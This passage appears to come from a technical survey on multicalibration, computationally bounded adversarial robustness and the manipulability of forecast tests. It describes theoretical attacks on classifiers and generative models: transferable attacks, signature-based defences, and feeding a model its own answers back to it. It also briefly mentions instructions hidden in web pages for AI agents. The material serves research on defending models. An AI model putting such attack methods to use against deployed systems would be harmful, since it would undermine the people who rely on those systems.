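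The bound on the network's running time is far less favorable than the one on its size. For the same k and ε, and ignoring a constant in the exponent, it is more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the running time of the tests. Some large increase in running time may be unavoidable. Cao and Vempala consider texts that give a large number followed by its prime factors. Someone can write these texts quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a small test can check them by multiplying the factors. But a model given only the number must factor it, and no known method does this quickly on an ordinary computer when the primes are large and random. The theorem is consistent with this because its bound allows the network enough time to try every possible answer of k tokens.

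The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest-loss network of a given size, which ordinary training methods don't guarantee. It covers only beginnings drawn from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply to an unusual prompt that someone writes to provoke bad behavior.

Even a model that meets all these conditions only resembles its training text. If the training texts are all correct derivations and a small test can check them, the model's derivations are nearly always correct too. But if 30% of the texts that answer some medical question repeat a dangerous myth, a model that passes the tests on these texts repeats it about 30% of the time. A model that always gave the right answer would fail, because a test that checks for the myth would have an advantage of 0.3. Developers who train a model further to be truthful or to refuse harmful requests are deliberately making its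 text distinguishable from the original data.

### Does it help in practice?

Ordinary training may already produce predictors that pass many of these tests, since correcting a failed test lowers the loss. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, examined this in about 40,000 experiments with eight datasets and ten types of model. Multicalibration algorithms need records that the original model hasn't seen, so for a fair comparison they gave the models without post-processing those records as extra training data. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. Post-processing helped the types of model that were poorly calibrated, but simpler calibration methods sometimes worked just as well. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained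 on incomplete labels, which were less calibrated to begin with and so had more room to improve.

The largest deployment is at Meta, where the algorithm from *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) runs on hundreds of models and makes more than a million predictions per second. It trains a set of small decision trees to correct a model, using the model's own prediction as an extra feature, and repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. The user names the features that matter but doesn't have to list any groups. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, and confirmed that stopping early is necessary.

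Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, once over a large collection of automatically generated groups and once over a short list of fewer than 15. They compared MCGrad with isotonic regression, which adjusts predictions without using groups; the original 2018 algorithm; and a method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025). The last two received the short list in advance.

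| Method | Average error reduction, generated groups | Average error reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Discretization-free method | 11.9% | 51% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

The discretization-free method did nearly as well as MCGrad on the groups it was given but much worse on the others. Passing a short list of tests was therefore poor evidence that the method would pass a larger class of tests.

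These gains look larger than Hansen and colleagues' findings would suggest, especially since the data here are tabular and the later discretization-free paper cites their study for the limited effect of post-processing on such data. Part of the reason may be that logistic regression is a simple model that misses many patterns that decision trees can find.

In live comparisons at Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that ignores groups. On a second platform with 120 models, MCGrad reduced the prediction loss for 88.7% of them, though the median reduction was only 1.39%. The ECE fell for 86% of the models but rose by at least 7.56% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad results and found mostly mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. In some cases, the training and test records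 clearly came from different populations.

The production figures come from the company that built the tool, and they measure overall performance, not errors within groups. Some of the improvement has little to do with calibration. For one model, a measure of how well it ranks likely cases above unlikely ones rose by 33%. Platt scaling does not change the ranking, so this gain must come from patterns the original model missed.

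Tax and colleagues also mention confidence scores for language models as a use of multicalibration. Here a case is a question with the model's answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. If a model's confidence score is 80% for every answer, but 95% of its geography answers and 65% of its law answers are correct, multicalibration across subjects would raise the geography scores and lower the law scores. The study by Hansen and colleagues offers limited guidance on this because it used language models as classifiers, and the largest had 90 million parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3 model, released the same year.

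## Does adversarial robustness fit the same definition?

So far, every case has come from Nature rather than from an adversary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the predictor fail, such as a photograph of a traffic sign with a few altered pixels. Defining a slight change requires a distance between inputs. A common choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) states the standard model more generally, with a known set of permitted changes for each input x.

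The usual demand is that no harmful change exists within a given distance r. A classifier h falls short of it by its robust risk,

Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ y ],

where x is a random input and y is its correct label. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, bound this risk by the sum of two parts. One is the ordinary error rate. The other is the boundary volume, the chance that a random input lies within r of a point where the classifier's answer changes. If a classifier gets 3% of inputs wrong and 5% of inputs lie that close to a change, its robust risk is at most 8%. For large modern systems, they write, a small boundary volume is still far from reach.

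The demand is strict because it covers so many inputs. A picture of 28 × 28 black or white pixels has about 2 × 10²² variants that differ from it in at most ten pixels, and a classifier fails if it gets even one of them wrong. On some simple distributions, no classifier with a noticeable error rate can meet the demand. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of such results. For example, if inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, then changing at most 300 bits per input can turn 99% of all inputs into ones it gets wrong.

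### A game against a limited attacker

A harmful change to an input does no damage if no attacker can find it. Garg and colleagues therefore replace the usual requirement, that no such change exists, with a game like the one that defines the security of a cipher, in which an attacker with limited computing power tries to find one.

1. A challenger trains a classifier h on random examples, then draws a new input x with label y.
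2. The attacker receives x and y. She may query h on any input and draw more examples from the same source.
3. She returns an input x′. She wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions and h gives it a label other than y.

The classifier may also reject an input as suspicious. Rejecting a changed input defeats the attack, but rejecting an unchanged one counts as an error, because otherwise a classifier could succeed by rejecting everything. The attacker can always return x unchanged and win if h is wrong about it, so her best chance of winning is at least the ordinary error rate.

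A classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every attacker of polynomial size wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. Running the challenger takes little computation, so anyone who claims to have broken a defence can prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning more than a fraction R of the rounds.

### Signing the inputs

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures to show that this weaker demand can be much easier to meet. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. She uses the secret key to compute a short string, the signature, for each message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. No efficient attacker without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on others.

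The construction starts with any classifier that works well on ordinary inputs but can be fooled by small changes to them. In a first version of the new task, each input is an old input x with a signature on it. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. An attacker who alters only the signature gains nothing, because the old classifier still receives the same x. If she alters x, she has to forge a signature for the altered version.

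This version is flawed because the learner would need the public key in addition to its examples, and only the holder of the secret key could generate examples. Garg and colleagues therefore use a fresh pair of keys for every example and attach the public key to the input. The attacker could then replace the key with one of her own and sign whatever she liked. To prevent this, the construction stores the public key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over a long string so that it can still be read after many positions have changed. Replacing the key then takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

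Suppose the old classifier errs on 2% of inputs, and changing 20 bits can fool it on 90% of inputs. Suppose also that the signature has 500 bits and the encoded key can still be recovered after 5,000 bit changes. An efficient attacker who can change up to 5,000 bits still wins only about 2% of the time. An attacker with unlimited computing power changes the 20 harmful bits, tries every possible signature until one is valid, and wins 90% of the time with at most 520 changes.

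A classifier can't always reject suspicious inputs, since a self-driving car has to react to every traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which the label depends on a signature. Each input contains a message, a public key and n copies of one short string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random invalid string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker would have to spoil all n copies, which takes more changes than she is allowed. To turn a 0 into a 1, she needs only one valid copy, but an efficient attacker cannot forge it, so her chance of winning is negligible. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by trying every string. She succeeds on every input with label 0, which is half of them, so her chance of winning is ½ and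 the classifier is no better than random guessing.

The defence checks that the input hasn't changed since someone signed it, but leaves the old classifier as fragile as before. Because anyone can sign any picture with a new key, it works only against attackers who stay within the distance limit. If a camera signed its photographs, a photograph of a real traffic sign with a sticker on it would still get a valid signature.

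Garg and colleagues constructed both tasks to show that limiting an attacker's computing power can help, and they leave open whether it can protect a natural task such as image classification. They answer the objection that their example is artificial by saying that nobody had previously proved that such a limit could help anywhere. The limit does not help in some settings. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2019 that if the parts of an input are independent and distance is the number of parts changed, an efficient attacker can find harmful changes to a small share of the input. The strings of random bits above meet these conditions, so limiting the attacker to efficient computation gives no protection there.

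### Why a gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose efficient attackers win against some learner's classifiers with probability at most α, attackers with unlimited computing power win with probability at least β, and β is noticeably larger than α. Then some problems in NP (those whose solutions are quick to check) are hard on average, not only in rare cases.

The problems come from the game. Each one consists of a trained classifier and an example, and solving it means finding a permitted change to the example that makes the classifier wrong. A proposed solution is quick to check if distances are easy to compute. At least a fraction β of the problems have a solution, but no efficient algorithm solves more than a fraction α.

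Many of the puzzles may have no solution, so the proof bundles them and requires solutions to only a fraction of each bundle, halfway between α and β. If α is 0 and β is ½, solving a bundle of 1,000 puzzles means solving 250 of them. About 500 have solutions, so nearly every bundle is solvable. Combining many bundles then makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

If P equaled NP, an efficient attacker who had the classifier's code could find a harmful change whenever one existed, so the game would be no easier for the defender than the usual demand. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between the game and the usual demand implies one-way functions, which the signatures need. A one-way function lets someone create a puzzle together with its solution, whereas here the person who creates the puzzle doesn't know the solution either.

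### When hardness hurts the defender

Limited computing power can also stop a defender from finding a robust classifier that exists. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Degwekar and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks where this happens. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) outlines the idea using a yes-or-no function that no efficient learner can predict from examples. Each input contains a string x, encoded with an error-correcting code, followed by one extra bit that gives the function's value at x, which is also the label. An ordinary classifier reads the extra bit and is always right unless an attacker flips that bit. A robust classifier has to ignore the bit and work out the label from x, so finding one would mean learning the function. With unlimited computing power, the defender could decode x and compute the label.

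Garg and colleagues add their signature scheme to such a task. No efficient learner can then produce a classifier that resists attackers with unlimited computing power, but a classifier exists that resists every efficient attacker.

For well-behaved data, robustness can require almost no extra computation. Lange and colleagues assume that inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions. They compare their learner with the best classifier whose boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within distance r of the boundary, is at most K · r for every r. The learner's error exceeds that classifier's by at most ε, and its boundary volume is at most a constant times K · r. When K · r is no larger than about ε, the learner takes about d^(K²/ε²) steps, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. This matches a lower bound that applies to a broad family of algorithms even when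 robustness is not required. The learner is not practical, since the exponent is already about 100 when K is 1 and ε is 0.1.

The obstacle was the search for the worst change near each input. The learner fits a polynomial, and finding a polynomial's largest value within a ball is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues add one more variable, a, an approach that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. They require the polynomial Q(x, a) to rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x. Then for every x′ within r of x,

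Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r),

so two evaluations bound the worst case. (The algorithm enforces the requirement only approximately, and the bounds fail on a small set of inputs.) The resulting guarantee holds against unlimited attackers. Without an assumption about the data, however, learning can take exponentially many examples.

### A distance chosen after training

All these results assume that the defender knows the distance in advance. For photographs, nobody has a formula for which changes people fail to notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see but can alter a large share of the pixel values. Döttling and colleagues construct a task in which not knowing the distance matters.

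In a simple version, an input consists of three ciphertexts that encrypt the same label bit under three different keys. Under the chosen distance, the attacker can replace one ciphertext but not the other two. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. If the distance is fixed before training, the learner can store the key to a ciphertext that the attacker can't replace, and the classifier is always right. If the attacker chooses the distance after training, she can first query the classifier with inputs in which one ciphertext encrypts the opposite bit. The answers reveal which key the classifier stores, and she then chooses a distance that allows her to replace the ciphertext it decrypts. A model that stores all three keys can withstand this attack by taking a majority vote of the decrypted bits.

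The full version has n ciphertexts and keys of length ℓ. A model of size ℓ is enough for robustness to a distance known during training, and a model of size n · ℓ is enough for robustness to every distance in the class. But for every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than n · ℓ/2, an efficient attacker can find a distance at which to fool it. With 10,000 ciphertexts, not knowing the distance makes the necessary model at least 5,000 times larger. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) avoids this increase, at least when tests receive only cases, outcomes and predictions. The bound on the predictor's size then depends on the size of the largest test and the tolerance, not on the number of tests in the class.

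### Attacks that fool every defender

An attacker need not start from a natural input. Someone who hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, for example, can write anything. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss drop the limit on distance from a natural input and instead require the attacker's inputs to look natural.

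A transferable attack is a single procedure that works against every defender up to a stated size, without seeing any of their models. Each defender receives an input, answers it, and may flag it as suspicious. The attack succeeds if the defender's answers are wrong with substantial probability and the defender flags the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones. Either condition is easy to meet alone. An attacker can avoid extra flags by forwarding natural inputs, or cause wrong answers by sending inputs far outside the usual range.

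Public-key encryption gives an attack that meets both conditions. Suppose each natural input contains a public key, a bit, and an encryption of that bit, and the label is the encrypted bit. This task is trivial to learn because the label also appears unencrypted. The attacker instead sends an unencrypted random bit and an encryption of a second, independent random bit. The correct answer is still the encrypted bit, which no efficient defender can guess noticeably more than half the time. An efficient defender also can't tell that the two bits may differ, since that would break the encryption.

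A defence consists of a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs. The defender publishes both and keeps only some random choices secret. For every attacker up to a stated size, either the classifier gets most of the attacker's inputs right or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. For example, suppose a number has label 1 if it is above an unknown threshold and label 0 otherwise. If the largest training example labelled 0 is 400 and the smallest labelled 1 is 410, the rule flags everything from 401 to 409. No attacker, however powerful, can cause an error outside that range, and with enough training examples natural inputs rarely fall inside it. This task has a bounded VC dimension, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) shows that all such tasks have defences against unlimited attackers.

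If a task has no transferable attack, then for each attacker there is some defender who withstands her. That doesn't yet give a single defender who withstands them all. Gluch and colleagues prove that for classification it nearly does, if one side has about the square of the other's computing power. Take any size S and any classification task that a learner with slightly fewer than √S gates can solve. Then at least one of the following exists:

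- a transferable attack with about S gates that works against every defender with slightly fewer than √S gates
- a defence with about S gates that works against every attacker with slightly fewer than √S gates.

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. The defender's score is the probability of a correct answer plus the advantage in telling the attacker's inputs from natural ones. Von Neumann's min-max theorem guarantees a value that each side can secure by choosing at random among its circuits. A mixture of about √S circuits, each with about √S gates, is nearly as good, and one circuit with about S gates can contain them all, which accounts for the square.

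If the value is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both parts of every small defender's score low, so it is a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and tosses a secret coin to choose between two ways of flagging. One flags whatever the defender's mixture flags, and the other flags inputs on which the mixture and the published classifier disagree. Disagreements are rare on natural inputs because both are usually right. If an attacker's inputs fool the published classifier but not the mixture, disagreements become more common and the flag rate rises.

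The theorem's guarantees are weak. For a task that a learner solves with an error below 1%, the attack makes every small defender err at least 10% of the time and changes the flag rate by less than one percentage point. The defence ensures only that each attacker either causes errors on fewer than 25% of her inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a change that small can take on the order of 400 million inputs. A developer also can't learn from the theorem whether a given task has an attack or a defence. Still, the theorem improves on *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, which had to include a third possibility, a watermark that lets a model's owner prove ownership.

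### Computing after the input arrives

The second way of flagging relies on each input having only one correct label, so that a disagreement proves someone is wrong. In a generative task, such as writing a program, two answers can both be valid. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic.

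Every input in this task has a level, which is the number of steps completed in a long computation that nobody can shortcut. The input includes a short proof that those steps were done. A valid answer to an input of level ℓ is another input of level at least ℓ + √ℓ, so an input of level 100 needs an answer of level 110 or higher. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. Natural inputs almost never have high levels, so a model can answer almost all of them with a few stored results from later in the computation.

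To attack a published model, the attacker feeds its answers back to it as new questions. Each valid answer raises the level, and about 2,000 rounds are enough to reach level one million. If training took S steps and the model must run in far fewer than √S steps, it can't answer correctly much beyond level S, so it eventually fails. The attacker then encrypts the question it failed on and sends that to the model, which can't distinguish it from any other encrypted input. The attacker can also check the model's answers to encrypted questions, by creating some for which she holds the decryption key.

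A defender who may compute after receiving the question can withstand this attack. He continues the computation in the question for √ℓ more steps, using a form of encryption that allows computing on encrypted data. An attacker with a budget of about S steps can't create a question far above level S, so about √S steps are always enough. This procedure doesn't need the trained model, so it also defeats every would-be transferable attack of that size.

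Late computation brings no comparable benefit for classification, because the defender could put the same computation into the flagging rule and compare its result with the published classifier's label. It is not known whether the choice between attack and defence also fails for classification below a quadratic gap, or whether some larger gap restores it for generative tasks.

Gluch and colleagues connect the result to a 2025 experimental finding by Zaremba and colleagues that reasoning models resist many attacks better when they compute for longer. The theorem gives that finding limited support, because its defender runs a separate computation with a proof attached, unlike a language model that reasons for longer. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested several defences that compute after seeing the input, and none improved on fixed models.

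### Searching and distinguishing

Written side by side, the two definitions have the same shape. For a predictor p and a classifier h, they require a small value of

- OI: the maximum, over tests T in a class, of | Pr[T(x, y) = 1] − Pr[T(x, y′) = 1] |
- computational robustness: the maximum, over attackers A in a class, of Pr[h(A(x)) ≠ y].

The second formula leaves out rejection. Both formulas take the largest average over a stated class. The usual robustness requirement instead takes the worst change for each input and then averages. The order makes no difference for an unlimited attacker, because she can find the worst change every time. A limited attacker may not find it, which creates the gap in the signature tasks.

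The attacker, however, chooses the classifier's input. A test draws cases at the rate they naturally occur, so an error on one case in a million adds at most one in a million to any test's advantage. Yet an attacker may be able to produce that error by slightly changing nearly any input. A guarantee that predictions will hold up in a new population does not solve this problem, because it weakens in proportion to how much more common a case becomes, and an attacker can make a one-in-a-million case appear every time. A classifier can therefore pass every test of calibration without being robust. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course by Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, likewise lists verifying average-case quality and certifying worst-case correctness as different tasks.

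For the same reason, the audit-and-correct loop has no direct counterpart in adversarial robustness. Each failed test in the loop allows a correction that brings the predictor closer to Nature by a fixed amount on average, so the loop must end. Adversarial training runs known attacks during training and penalizes the classifier when they succeed. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* calls it arguably the most successful defence in practice. But correcting an input that almost never occurs in nature hardly changes the average error, so the same argument doesn't limit the number of rounds of adversarial training. Lange and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects only against attacks the developer anticipated.

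An attacker also differs from a test in that a test receives a sample and outputs one bit, while an attacker has to produce a whole input. Cryptography has security definitions for both tasks. Ciphers must prevent an adversary from distinguishing ciphertexts, and signatures must prevent an adversary from finding a forgery. Computational robustness is closer to the definition for signatures. In an audit of predictions, the hard part is finding a test, which can then be run routinely on new records. An attacker may have to search again for every input, even when checking the result is easy.

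The bound for repeated attempts carries over in part. If an attacker wins each game with probability at most R, she wins at least one of k games with probability at most k · R. But unlike the risk for a cipher, R includes the classifier's ordinary error rate. Even without an attack, a classifier that errs on 2% of natural inputs has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred of them.

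Auditing robustness also requires information that records don't contain. An auditor tests a predictor by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, but an input that an attacker has made up has no recorded outcome. Garg and colleagues' game uses the label of the original input instead, which is reasonable if small changes never alter the correct answer. That holds for changing a few pixels in a photograph, but changing one entry in a patient's file, such as a diagnosis, can change the patient's real risk.

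Finally, the theorems differ in what they assume. The audit-and-correct loop produces a predictor that passes every test in the class, whether or not any problem is computationally hard. If P equaled NP, every defence that relies on attackers being unable to find a harmful change would fail. The loop would still work, and its search for a failed test might become easier.

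## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the tests?

The predictors in earlier sections faced a fixed population. Statisticians and economists have long studied a different game, in which a forecaster announces a chance of rain each evening and sees the weather the next day. Nature may follow any process, even one that responds to earlier forecasts. The forecaster may use private coin tosses to choose a forecast, and Nature has to choose tomorrow's weather without seeing how the coins landed. A tester then judges the record of forecasts and weather.

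A forecaster can pass some tests without knowing any meteorology. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers a tester who only compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the number of rainy days. She forecasts 100% when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive and 50% when it is zero. The total never moves more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, even if every forecast after the first was completely wrong.

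### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is harder, because each forecast value has to match how often it rains on the days that value is used. A forecaster who makes no random choices can't guarantee this. An adversary who controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast value is off by at least 50 percentage points. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be almost certain of becoming calibrated on any sequence of weather, without knowing anything about the process that produces it.

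*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that such a strategy exists. The forecaster plays a zero-sum game against Nature over a fixed number of days, and may use only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Her penalty is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The proof starts with the case where Nature must announce its strategy, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain given the weather so far and round it to the nearest permitted value. If there are many more than k³ days, her expected penalty is at most 1/k.

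By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a finite game like this one when both sides may randomize. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected penalty at or below 1/k against every Nature, even if the forecaster has to commit first. This strategy works without any knowledge of Nature's probabilities, which the forecaster had in the first half of the proof.

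A tester can also require forecasts to be calibrated on the days that a rule selects. Suppose two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but it fails on a rule that selects the days after two dry days, when it always rains. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that, for any countable list of such rules, a forecaster without knowledge can still be calibrated on the days that each rule selects. The list can include every rule that a computer program can carry out. This is close to multicalibration, with rules for selecting days in place of groups of people.

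### Every test with a deadline

In the same year Alvaro Sandroni proved a far more general result, which covers any test that meets two conditions. The test must end after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who announces the actual probabilities must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the weather. For every such test, some randomized strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of weather.

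A test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows the test, but nothing about the process, can randomize her forecasts so that she is likely to pass on every possible sequence. Sandroni's theorem shows that every test meeting the two conditions is manipulable. The proof uses the same game, with passing as the forecaster's payoff. Any random choice of weather by Nature is itself a process, and a forecaster who knew that process could pass by announcing it. The min-max theorem then reverses the order of moves, so the forecaster has a random strategy that is likely to pass whatever Nature does. Picking the test at random and hiding the choice doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds of each test, because a random choice among tests that pass the true process is itself a test that passes it.

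Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example with an explicit strategy. The tester has her own probability for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n days, and she passes anyone who gave the actual sequence a higher probability than she did. An ignorant forecaster starts with the tester's probabilities, picks one sequence at random, lowers its probability to zero and raises all the others in proportion. The forecaster then passes unless the sequence she picked occurs. With ten days, her chance of failing is 1 in 1,024, whichever sequence occurs.

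The theorem covers only tests that pass a forecaster who reports the true process, whatever that process is. A tester who can rule out some processes may be able to design a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. Suppose one coin of unknown bias decides every day's weather, and the forecaster must name the bias in advance. Nature can choose the coin at random from many, but the forecaster can't give that mixture of coins as an answer, so the min-max argument fails. Pomatto proves that a restricted set of processes is testable exactly when some mixture of them is far from every process in the set.

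The audits in earlier sections resemble the coin. Cases come independently from one population, and a fixed program can't adjust its predictions to the outcomes in the audit. A forecaster who knows nothing can reliably pass only if she sees outcomes as she goes along. Suppose the audit only checks whether the average prediction is within 0.01 of the true rate. There are about 50 possible rates far enough apart that no guess is within 0.01 of two of them. So any method of guessing has at most about a 2% chance of passing for at least one of these rates.

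This kind of protection depends on what the tester assumes. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) consider a tester who assumes only that the order of the days doesn't matter. That assumption allows the data to be flips of a coin whose bias was chosen at random, and a forecaster who knows nothing can again pass any test that has a deadline and passes a forecaster who knows the truth.

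### Forecasts for weather that never came

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove that, however long the tester is willing to wait, a test can be manipulated if it passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities and bases any rejection only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), they avoid this result by requiring a complete theory at the start. The theory must give a chance of rain after every possible history, most of which will never happen.

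A simplified version of the test uses one reference history, in which it never rains. Given a theory, the tester finds the first day t for which the theory assigns a probability of at most 1% to the event "dry through day t, but rain at some later time." Such a day always exists because this probability shrinks to zero as t grows. She rejects the theory if the event happens, so a correct theory fails with a probability of at most 1%. For a theory with a 30% chance of rain every day, t is 13, since 0.7¹³ is just under 0.01.

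For any random method of choosing theories, there is a day T late enough that t falls on or before T for at least 99% of the theories the method produces. If it stays dry through day T and then rains, the forecaster fails with a probability of at least 99%. No random method is likely to pass on every sequence, so the test is not manipulable.

Two theories show why the test needs forecasts for histories that didn't happen. Both give a 0.1% chance of rain on each of the first 21 days, as long as the weather stays dry. From day 22, the first theory keeps the chance at 0.1% for as long as the drought lasts, while the second lowers it to zero. Suppose the first rain falls on day 21. The test does not reject the first theory, because under it rain was bound to come eventually, but it rejects the second, under which rain after such a long dry start was very unlikely. Yet the two theories made identical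 forecasts through day 21, and differ only in what they would have forecast if the drought had continued.

Olszewski and Sandroni are cautious about using such tests because the sequences on which an ignorant forecaster fails may never occur, and a theory that survives the test need not be close to the truth. The test can reject a theory after finitely many days but can never finally accept it. They also prove that a test is manipulable if, whenever it accepts a theory, it does so in finite time. This holds even if the test can use the whole theory.

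A tester who checks what a theory predicts after a history that didn't happen is doing the same thing as one who queries a program about an invented patient, since both evaluate a function at an input that never occurred. But the two practices rest on different theorems, and neither theorem implies the other. In the work of Dwork and colleagues, queries spare a test with limited computing power a long calculation. In Olszewski and Sandroni's test, the tester has unlimited computing power, and the answers matter because they commit the forecaster to claims about the distant future. Such answers don't protect an audit that has to issue a pass by a certain date against this kind of manipulation, so their 2009 result is a poor argument for query access in ordinary audits.

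### What limited computing power changes

The min-max theorem shows that a strategy exists but gives no quick way to find it. In the calibration game, a forecaster with ten days and 11 permitted forecasts has 11¹⁰²³ (about 10¹⁰⁶⁵) strategies to mix. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) asked what happens when the forecaster must compute her forecasts efficiently. They found fast tests that she can't pass by strategy alone.

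In the factoring test, the tester reads the outcomes as binary digits that encode a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, the tester multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to each digit of the list and fails her if the product is below ε.

A forecaster who knows Nature's probabilities fails only when the correct factors appear although their true probability, given the number, was below ε, and this happens with probability below ε. A forecaster without this knowledge has to be prepared for any number, so she must always give the correct factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by showing her its digits, drawing further digits from her forecasts, and repeating until these are the correct factors. At an ε of 0.01, this takes about 100 attempts on average. So if no efficient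 randomized algorithm can factor large numbers, no efficient forecaster can manipulate the test, even though the test itself runs in time proportional to the length of the record. The test uses no forecasts for histories that did not occur.

Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test in which the outcomes record a conversation between someone proving a claim and someone checking the proof. To pass it without knowledge, a forecaster must be able to solve every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. A third result, which needs no unproved assumption, is that for any limit on the forecaster's running time, a somewhat slower test catches every forecaster within the limit. For a single forecaster, the test computes her forecasts in advance and builds a sequence of outcomes, each of which she considers at most 50% likely. If that sequence occurs, the test fails anyone who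 gave it a tiny probability.

Fortnow and Vohra seem to go too far when they conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. The factoring test partly detects a lack of computing power rather than a lack of knowledge. If Nature picks two large primes at random and reveals their product first, even a forecaster who knows exactly how Nature works will fail unless she can factor the product.

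By contrast, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) prove in *Can theories be tested?* that if Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, a completely uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that a forecaster who knows Nature's distribution would pass. The theorem can't apply to the factoring test with random primes, because it would then provide a fast way to factor. But the factoring test doesn't resemble practical problems such as weather forecasting, and an uninformed forecaster needs little computation to pass the calibration tests that people use.

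### Pass-or-fail tests and distinguishers

Sandroni's theorem concerns tests that a forecaster tries to pass, and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities nearly always passes. In outcome indistinguishability (OI), neither output of a test counts as passing. Only the test's advantage counts against the predictor, meaning how much the test's probability of outputting 1 changes when real outcomes are replaced with outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities.

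Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a test that estimates the rate of outcome 1 in each of two groups. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the gap between the rates, and otherwise outputs 1. In the earlier example, the rates are 80% in group A and 20% in group B, so with enough records the test outputs 1 on real outcomes about 40% of the time. It nearly always outputs 1 on outcomes simulated from a constant prediction of 0.5. If an output of 1 counted as passing a test of equal treatment, the bad predictor would nearly always pass and the real outcomes would usually fail. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover this test, because the true probabilities can fail it. But when the test is used to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, it has an advantage of about 0.6, which shows that the predictor is wrong.

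However, this difference does not stop ignorant forecasters from passing. Because OI and multicalibration are equivalent, a class of distinguishers that look at one case at a time can be turned into a class of calibration tests. A true forecaster passes these tests, and so can an ignorant forecaster who sees the outcomes as they arrive.

### Forecasting defensively

In 2005, Vovk and colleagues developed a direct way of doing this, called defensive forecasting. The forecaster picks a probability of rain that will do well on the tests whether or not it rains, without trying to guess which will happen.

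Suppose there are N tests. Test i has a weight hᵢ(x, p) between −1 and 1, where x is what the forecaster knows that day and p is her forecast, and the weight changes continuously with p. For each test she keeps a running total Vᵢ of hᵢ(x, p) · (y − p), where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Before each forecast she looks at the function

S(p) = V₁h₁(x, p) + V₂h₂(x, p) + … + V_N h_N(x, p).

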